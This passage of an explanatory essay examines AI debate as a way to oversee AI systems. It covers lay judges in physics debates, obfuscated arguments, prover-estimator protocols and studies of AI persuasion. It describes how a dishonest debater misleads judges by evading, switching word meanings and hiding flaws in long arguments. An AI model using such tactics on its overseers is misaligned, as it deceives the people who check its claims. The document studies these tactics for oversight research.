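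Recursive explanation should therefore help lay judges most when a claim is hard because it is long. Examples include calculations, counts, document searches, formal proofs, and plans with many ordinary parts, such as a holiday. The judge already understands the ideas used in each step, but there are too many steps to check them all.

Cutting an argument into steps works less well when the evidence is scattered across a large body of material, or when recognising it takes training on thousands of examples. Larger trees of steps may help with scattered evidence, as Ought hoped. When recognition depends on such training, a track record on cases with known answers is probably more useful than an explanation.

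Splitting an argument into steps helps least when the judge misunderstands the words. Smaller steps would have given CP, the student who thought time was like potential energy, more sentences to agree with, but they would not have corrected her misunderstanding. An opponent might have exposed it with a well-chosen question, but CP would then have had to change her idea of time during the debate.

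## What happened when non-experts judged debates about physics?

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI staged debates about physics problems for judges who knew little physics. People who understood the problems stood in for AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One debater defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer with any argument that might persuade the judges.

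The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems on subjects from mechanics to relativity that need careful thought but little mathematics. The researchers had also tried questions about written texts, with judges who saw only a few quotations. They chose physics partly because its concepts would be unfamiliar and confusing to the judges. For that reason, the debates are probably the most direct test of whether recursive explanation works for laypeople.

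A good question had one clear answer that the debaters understood but smart, attentive judges often got wrong. The researchers avoided questions that one simple insight could settle. They also had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos show what the toy does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

The researchers also screened the judges, at least later on. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that candidates in 2020 took a short critical reasoning test and a physics quiz much easier than the debate problems. The researchers accepted only people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one physics question wrong.

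The team's target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They had originally planned to measure whether debates helped judges more than a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. They switched to a high fixed target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage and because this let them try new rules faster.

### An hour with able judges

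In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The judges were online workers who tended to rush. The researchers replaced them with very smart, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but these judges weren't reliable either.

The honest debater was supposed to home in on the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument, but the dishonest debater could often prevent this. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had varying density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Sometimes the dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements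 within that framework, which was very hard to rebut.

Barnes explained to Filan that closer reading wouldn't have solved this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, someone who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which alleged mistake to look into.

An hour is also very little time to learn the physics. At the rate students learn in ordinary courses, an hour would not raise their score on a test of basic mechanics by even one question. But the judges may have failed mainly because of the evasions, so the result doesn't show how much a well-run hour could have taught them.

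### What is "the displacement due to the iceberg"?

In one of the team's favourite questions, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

Suppose the cube contains 92 grams of ice and a 20-cubic-centimetre bubble of air, which weighs almost nothing. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the cube pushes aside 92 grams, or 92 cubic centimetres, of water. The ice melts into 92 cubic centimetres of water, which exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface, so the level stays the same.

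In the debates, the cube became an iceberg in a tub, and a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If the bubble was entirely below the waterline and fills with water when the air escapes, the volumes below the surface are:

| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 72 cm³ | 92 cm³ |
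| Air | 20 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
| Total | 92 cm³ | 92 cm³ |

The dishonest debater could switch between two meanings of "the iceberg" to suit the objection. When challenged on whether the displacement increases, they meant only the ice. Its displacement does increase, from 72 to 92, but the water doesn't spill over because the air no longer takes up any room. When challenged on whether the water would spill over, they meant the ice and the air together. An increase in their combined displacement would make the water spill over, but there isn't one.

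Barnes and colleagues list further meanings. The displacement "due to" the ice could mean the space the ice takes up under water (72 here) or the water its weight pushes aside (92). "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the air's buoyancy. The iceberg also displaces air.

A physicist would immediately ask for the total volume below the waterline, because that determines the water level. A layperson probably thinks of displacement vaguely, as how far something pushes into the water, which covers both meanings. Like someone who treats heat and temperature as one thing, they can't notice when a debater switches between the two. The honest debater could try to explain the difference in only a few hundred characters, but this didn't work reliably. The researchers considered volume and displacement relatively easy concepts and expected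 much more trouble with unfamiliar ones.

### Narrower rounds and questions to a copy

The team's first remedy was to divide the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters made two to four short claims to support their position and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate. This made evasion harder because a debater who challenged an objection had to defend that particular point.

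Someone still had to choose which objection to pursue. In a later version, a debater gave up a small part of their score each time they made this choice. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could expect to regain those points by exposing it, but a dishonest one who kept attacking sound claims would only lose points. This also stopped dishonest debaters from prolonging the debate indefinitely.

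Narrower rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, though, because a short claim can mean more things out of context. A debater might say that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first group is 2, 3 and 5, and the second is 5 and 7 if "between" includes 5. Both of these smaller counts are correct on that reading, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

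The second remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says that "between" includes 5, the opponent attacks the addition, and if it says that "between" excludes 5, the opponent attacks the claim that there are two primes in the second group. If copies contradict each other, the opponent shows this to the judge.

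In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether "displacement" includes the air. If it doesn't, the water needn't spill over, and if it does, the displacement doesn't increase. The researchers couldn't save a copy of a human debater, so they had the two sides discuss beforehand how they would answer, and went back to an earlier round when an answer was unexpected.

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE, the class in the original theorem. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but published no overall rate of correct verdicts. They were trying out rules more than running a controlled experiment, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work.

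Cross-examination helps a lay judge because the opponent, who understands the concept, separates the meanings. The judge doesn't need to know any physics to see that one copy answered yes and another answered no. If the copies agree, the judge has to decide whether the argument works with that meaning. This is easy enough for the iceberg, where the judge can add up the volumes of ice and air, but it would be much harder if both meanings were technical and unfamiliar to the judge.

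### Arguments too big for either debater

The researchers couldn't fix one remaining problem. In a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another, Barnes argued both sides. The dishonest side used a principle that relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, because a simpler argument from the impossibility of perpetual motion contradicted it, but couldn't find the mistake in the dishonest side's argument.

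Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find, even if both know that the conclusion is false. Mathematics has a similar problem, because a quick test can prove that some enormous numbers have factors without revealing them. If a debater divides the possible factors of such a number into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains none, the opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but may be unable to find out which.

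The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent disputes without identifying a faulty step. An honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain an error somewhere. Whether or not there is an error, the judge sees a complicated argument that the two sides disagree about, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were already very long. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees, and each had about 30 claims even though less than half of the tree was filled in. An argument for the right answer to a problem about three floating icebergs had more than 20 claims, although only one branch had reached a statement simple enough to judge. If the debate had ended at one particular claim, the honest side would probably have lost, because it would have needed to discuss gravity,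 buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

With so many steps, the debaters hardly disagree about any one of them. Suppose an argument ends in 60 simple statements and exactly one is false. An honest debater who has no idea which one is false can only say that each is about 98% likely to be true, while the dishonest debater says 100%. In the trees Barnes and Christiano drew, the largest disagreement about a final statement was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

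It does seem unreasonable. A judge has to be about 99.8% sure of each step to be 90% sure of an argument in which 60 independent steps must all hold. Laypeople may well feel that sure, but their certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right.

### Why experts need fewer steps

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the difference between how experts know something and how they can explain it. An expert has concepts that make the argument short. A physicist can settle the ice question by saying that a floating object displaces its own weight of water and that melting doesn't change the weight. A layperson also needs to be told what "displaces" means, why the weight of the water matters, and why the bubble makes no difference. Each explanation adds claims that someone can dispute.

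The physicist's two sentences are an example of chunking. Expanding them helps a judge who hasn't learned the chunks, but makes the argument harder for the experts to check. They would quickly notice a mistake in the two sentences, but may miss one among 60 statements in everyday language, because they don't normally think about the problem that way. Breaking an argument down for laypeople can therefore weaken the protection that an expert opponent provides.

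Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked on many earlier problems, and they can't turn that experience into a step-by-step proof. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, an unnecessarily complicated argument might look "a bit fishy", because arguments about energy tend to be simpler than ones about forces. Barnes would have had no such intuition in quantum physics. A lay judge wouldn't have it in mechanics either, and an honest debater who has it can't easily pass it on.

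The evidence that obfuscated arguments are common is fairly weak. The team looked at some examples and judged that people could probably get good at making them, but didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that they hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. In 2025, Barnes added that the honest debaters might have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from several independent lines of evidence.

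### A debater who only has to be unsure

Theorists have since looked for rules that don't require the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a protocol in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. However, one side has to write out the complete argument in a form people could check, which loses much of the advantage of following a single path through the argument.

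In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into simpler ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points are at stake in later rounds.

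Suppose Alice splits a false claim into five, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be 20 percentage points too low. If she splits that claim into five more in the next round, hiding any error among them, Bob can give each a 96% chance and be off by only 4 points. Alice can't gain much from such small errors, so it isn't worthwhile for her to make an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Bob had to find the false claim in the earlier protocol, but here he only has to give probabilities that reflect his uncertainty.

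The difficulty is that Bob can use the same doubts against a true argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the simpler claims rarely change the conclusion:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance of error in any one of the simpler claims, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to those errors. If 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, at least 17 of those 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is about 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 claims to be true, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 99.

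The honest Alice must also know the right answer to every claim she makes. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that honesty is rewarded on average, not that the judge will be right about each question. The computation that the proof allows Bob also grows roughly eightfold with each extra part a claim is split into. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

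The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. It is a serious limitation for the physics debates, because the explanation of the floating ice depends on every step being correct. In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The original problem was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which the protocol doesn't do if it rejects both.

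An honest debater could try to make the argument stable by adding independent evidence. In the ice debate, this might be a calculation, a report of an experiment and an argument about energy. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. A layperson might well count two arguments as independent when both rely on the same principle of buoyancy, and would then be too confident if that principle had been misapplied.

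*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules for the same kind of stable argument. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random, and is more likely to pick those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support her, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a study she has misrepresented. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question and against any opponent, not just on average.

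It may still take many debates to catch a lie. If ρ is 4 at each of five levels, a single debate might have only a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of exposing a false claim. A 90% chance of catching it would then take about 2,400 debates, or about 400 hours of judging at ten minutes per verdict. This is still far less work than checking all 9.5 billion final statements in a tree with 99 branches at each step. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better for such arguments if it uses human judgement only for verdicts.

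These theories have had little testing in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, distinguishes its experiment from protocols designed to handle obfuscated arguments.

### Did the judges learn any physics?

The theorems treat human judgement as an oracle that correctly answers any sufficiently simple question, so they don't address what a judge has to know. Another theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), shows that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate, since the number of bits inspected grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But a judge who doesn't know what displacement is can misjudge even a very short statement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments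 as separate assumptions.

The OpenAI team didn't measure whether judges learned anything. They used the physics quiz only to select judges, and didn't report giving it again after the debates. A judge who picked the right answer about the iceberg may have learned how buoyancy works, or may just have noticed that one debater kept dodging questions. Asking the judge about a different floating object could have helped show which had happened.

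Barnes told Filan that a debate isn't meant to make the judge understand the answer, whereas Bowman wanted a human to understand it fully. If Barnes is right, a judge could do the job well while learning almost no physics, as long as the opponent challenges whatever is false. The opponent can't do this when an argument is obfuscated.

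## Do judges in later oversight experiments learn the subject?

Most later experiments avoided the difficulty the iceberg caused, because they used questions that judges already had the concepts to think about. In some experiments the judges lacked a text that the debaters had read, and in others they lacked a skill, such as programming. A debater can supply a missing passage by quoting it, but can't supply a missing concept that way. Only a few recent studies used subjects that most judges probably didn't know.

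### When judges lacked only a text

Michael and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. The debaters had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies. Some questions were flawed, so the realistic maximum was about 92%, and judges in debates could hardly have done much better by reading the whole story.

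Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

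In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Their human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Letting the judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

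These are good results, but the judges already understood everything the stories were about. The results also depended heavily on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story. In a physics debate, a genuine textbook quotation can still mislead a judge who doesn't know what "displacement" means.

### When judges lacked skill

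Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, directly compared different kinds of gap between judges and debaters, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over giving the judge no help depended on what the judge lacked.

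When only the debaters had the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Judges did even better when they could read the text themselves. Debate helped much less on questions about subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, where judges and debaters saw the same material. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant improvement, and Gemma 7B did worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, so these judges may not have made full use of the debates.

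They also tried a more realistic kind of consultancy, in which the consultant argued for whichever answer it thought was right. On the questions without a text, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and a few more of the right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. In this 2026 study, a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five model pairings, judges scored 14 to 16 points higher with a critic than with only the first model's defence of its own solution. The score gives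 equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. One of these gains fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no real difference.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also saw the rebuttals. A second adviser defending the solution helped much less than a critic, at least on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more to read.

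How judges used the criticism also seemed to matter. In the successful pairings, they nearly always checked it themselves, while in the unsuccessful ones they often summarised what each side had said and then picked one. When gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

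Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each in *When does debate help a weak judge?* In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a single root, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. A point's subtree consists of the point itself and everything below it. The proposed program rejected impossible totals only if they were smaller than the number of points. The critic objected that a tree with three points can't have a total of 3, because the smallest possible total is 5. The judge could check this by adding up the smallest case, in which two points are attached directly to the root and the subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1. Without the critic, the judge had accepted the program after testing only the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case.

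In the other case, a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence and presented a table in which the program treated zero as a special case. The program had no such special case, as the judge would have discovered by reading the code.

The study can't show that the lack of checking caused these failures. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so it could give little help. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. But the distinction between checking and testimony applies well to people. A reader who has just learned what a subtree is can check the critic's arithmetic. If the critic had said that a field theory's lowest-energy state has an energy of zero, most readers could only have taken its word for it. A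 lay judge may rely on testimony out of laziness, but may also be unable to check the claim.

### Half an hour with a search engine

Judges who lack a concept could also try to learn it themselves. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote in 2023, gives some idea of how well this works. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would have given 25%. People with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% without the questions they later recognised as flawed.

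If every answer is either known or a guess, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The question writers made the questions hard to answer with a search engine, so the outsiders' result isn't a fair estimate of what half an hour of reading can teach about an average topic. The outsiders also had nobody to explain things to them. Still, an AI system's disputed claims are likely to resemble these questions more than average ones, and even able, motivated people couldn't make up for years of training in half an hour.

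In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people did much better on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Ten people who researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without any AI, chose the right one of two answers 73% of the time. After the same correction for guessing, they knew about 46% of the answers. The questions probably required fewer new concepts. One Lojban question, for example, asks whether "klaku" or "krixa" is the right word for crying at a funeral, which a good dictionary could settle. The sample was also very small, and individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

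Another 106 people saw GPT-4's answer before they did their research. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time, and their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, so they would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to research, which didn't help. Specialists thought only about 40% of the points would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

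The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think this was confirmation bias, in which people notice and remember whatever supports an answer they already expect to be right. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a person confirms can make the whole answer look more reliable.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about similar questions for around seven minutes each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% the model achieved alone. People who first read the AI's arguments for both answers did no better overall, but did better on the questions the model got wrong. This is some evidence for debate, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

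Recchia and colleagues also reexamined Bowman and colleagues' encouraging 2022 results, in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the factual questions, people who sent more than one message were less likely to be right. This may be because they asked more about harder questions. But it also fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they know and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest, which works only as long as people know things that the AI doesn't.

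### Strong beliefs and unfamiliar technology

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges who already had strong opinions on COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Each judged several claims as true or false, with help from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, who cited scientific sources. Sessions took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy.

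The average for consultancy doesn't show how easily a single consultant changed judges' minds. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half of them ended up with the wrong one. Judges who accepted the consensus were misled this way more often than sceptics, perhaps because they were more willing to trust a source that cited scientific papers. Sceptics scored 4.7 percentage points higher after debates than after consultancies, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

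Many claims about COVID-19 use concepts that most people have, such as masks and infection. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). The 507 participants were laypeople, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Judges were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 41.3% before, but consultancy didn't help.

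All four of the following studies used human judges who chose between two answers.

| Study | What the judges lacked | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Evidence on disputed claims | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of new technology | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

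Debate beat consultancy by about ten percentage points in every case, but judges' accuracy varied widely. Adding an opponent seems to help judges about as much in an unfamiliar subject as in a familiar one, but not enough to make up for what they don't know. The studies also differ in other ways. The judges of the stories had weeks of practice and no strong beliefs about the characters, and the debaters could show them passages that were certainly genuine.

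The last row is also the least certain. Based on its percentages, only about 90 judges read a debate and then answered the question it was about. Their improvement is statistically significant, but their initial score was unusually low, and with so few people, a final score of 57.6% could be due to guessing.

Carro and colleagues also came closest to testing whether judges learned anything they could use elsewhere. Some judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed might read a debate about American policy towards such planes in the 1970s, then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate has convinced the judge that airlines flew these planes, they should choose the commercial flight.

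Judges got 58.4% of these other questions right, almost the same as after debates on the question itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two scores could be as large as about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. Passing the test also required little more than knowing a fact. The researchers had told the debaters to argue from a consistent general position, so a judge could pass by remembering which position had seemed right. Someone could learn that supersonic airliners existed without learning why they were so loud or expensive to run.

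Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers combined the verdicts of several judges by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Voting should help most when judges make different mistakes, and much less when nearly all of them have the same misconception, as people often do about force.

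### How much does confidence help?

Developers could discard verdicts that judges are unsure about. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues applied the same cut-off to judges who had read debates about unfamiliar technology, and only 74% of the remaining verdicts were right. Raising the cut-off to 85% left little more than a quarter of the verdicts and hardly improved their accuracy.

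The two studies asked about confidence differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But one would expect this gap if people judge their knowledge of a story better than their knowledge of a science. Judges know when they haven't seen a quotation about a character's motive, but they have no reason to feel unsure about "displacement" if they don't know it has two meanings.

Debate seems to make judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy does. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

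The most confident judges are overconfident even when the material is familiar. Michael and colleagues found that judges of human debates who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Some of them had stopped too soon. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could respond to their latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would be a simple remedy.

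### When the debater persuades better than any human

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with very good human persuaders. In one experiment, 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, discussed British policy with people by text. They chose the issues themselves, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser increased the average donation by about 7p, and one with AI by about 21p.

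The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well across groups of persuaders, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

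People also seemed unable to tell which claims were accurate. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The AI's advantage was 7.0 points with people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 with those who knew more.

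These were opinions on policy, with one persuader and no opponent, so the study is better evidence about consultancy than about debate. If both sides are equally persuasive, the honest one may still have an advantage. When Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive, AI judges of the story debates became more accurate, whereas making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate. But those judges could rely on genuine quotations. A judge who can't check either side's claims may side with whoever makes more of them, and a dishonest debater can produce false claims faster than an opponent can refute them.

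Strict word limits would reduce this danger, and most debate experiments have them. Carro and colleagues, for example, allowed each debater 100 words per turn. But word limits also leave less room for teaching, which was already a problem in the physics debates. The long explanations a judge needs to learn a concept are apparently also what makes AI so persuasive, whether or not it is right.

The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. This is reassuring for politics but not for oversight, because developers would use a judge's verdict long before the effect faded.

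### Testing the verdict and the concept together

Of these experiments with human judges, only the one by Carro and colleagues tested whether judges could answer questions other than the one they had heard about. Recchia and colleagues gave tests after their first experiment, but these measured numeracy and logical reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they felt they had learned, but false claims can inflate those answers. Therefore, neither the high accuracy in the story debates nor the low accuracy on unfamiliar subjects shows how much judges learned.

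A better experiment would use a concept that experts understand and judges don't, such as the relativity of simultaneity. Judges would take a short test and then decide a debate about the two volcanoes and the spacecraft. Afterwards, they would answer questions about different situations, such as lamps at the two ends of a moving train. At least one question should have a wrong answer that appeals to people who think the effect is only a delay in the light reaching them. Other judges would hear a consultant, spend the same time with an honest tutor, or get no help. Another test a week later would show whether any learning had lasted.

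If many judges gave the right verdict but failed the new questions, debate would be helping people choose correctly without teaching them the concept. If such judges were rare, most right verdicts would come from people who had understood it. But able people will tend to do well on both the verdict and the questions, so a correlation alone can't show that understanding improves verdicts. To test this, the researchers could teach the concept to a random half of the judges for a few hours before the debate, then compare how often each half chose correctly.

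Such a study would need nearly 400 judges in each group to reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 60%. That is about four times as many as read and then judged a debate on the same question in the study of unfamiliar technology. Running the debates both with and without strict word limits would also be worthwhile, because the extra length that helps an honest debater teach may help a dishonest one just as much.

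## Can a judge reach the right verdict without understanding the subject?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never looked at the studies, and many couldn't assess them if they did. Their belief is still reasonable. John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if a researcher has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to think the researcher does, then the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim too. Those reasons concern the researcher's training and work, so the layperson may not need to understand the evidence at all.

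Physicists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper. It would be odd to hold a debate judge to a standard that experts don't meet.

Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to the expert. The layperson can raise objections, but only an expert can tell whether an objection is good. However, Hardwig allows a layperson to distrust an expert who has an interest in the outcome, and this exception applies to AI debate because developers train both debaters to win. Hardwig also grants that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding between them without finding out which expert is better. A debate creates that disagreement on purpose.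 A judge could avoid it by deferring to a single AI system, but would then need some other reason to trust the system, which oversight is supposed to provide.

### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) is more hopeful about novices who must choose between two experts without time to become experts themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Most of these don't help a novice choose when the two experts are copies of the same AI system, as in many debate experiments.

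A novice usually can't tell whether the technical statements in an argument are true, or how well they support the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, calls it extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle the issue themselves. Goldman suggests that they look at how the debate goes instead. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more about the subject and so is more likely to be right. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too.

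Two copies of one AI know the same things, so if one debates better, it could be because its side is easier to defend, and can't be because it knows more. Similarly, when two equally strong chess players play on from an unequal position, the winner probably started with the better position. If the truth is easier to defend, this may be a better reason than Goldman's to trust the winner of a debate. But it doesn't help when an argument is obfuscated. The judge also has to recognise when a debater has answered an objection, which the judges of the iceberg debates often couldn't do.

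Agreement from other experts is worth much less than it seems if they all think alike. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim 80% of the time when claims of that kind are true and 20% of the time when they are false. The strength of X's opinion as evidence is the ratio of these two figures:

P(X believes it | it is true) / P(X believes it | it is false) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

A judge who started at 50-50 should now be 80% sure. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the judge multiplies the odds by another ratio:

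P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the same view independently, Y is four times as likely to agree with X when X is right as when X is wrong, and the judge should be about 94% sure. But if Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong, the judge should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing however many of them there are.

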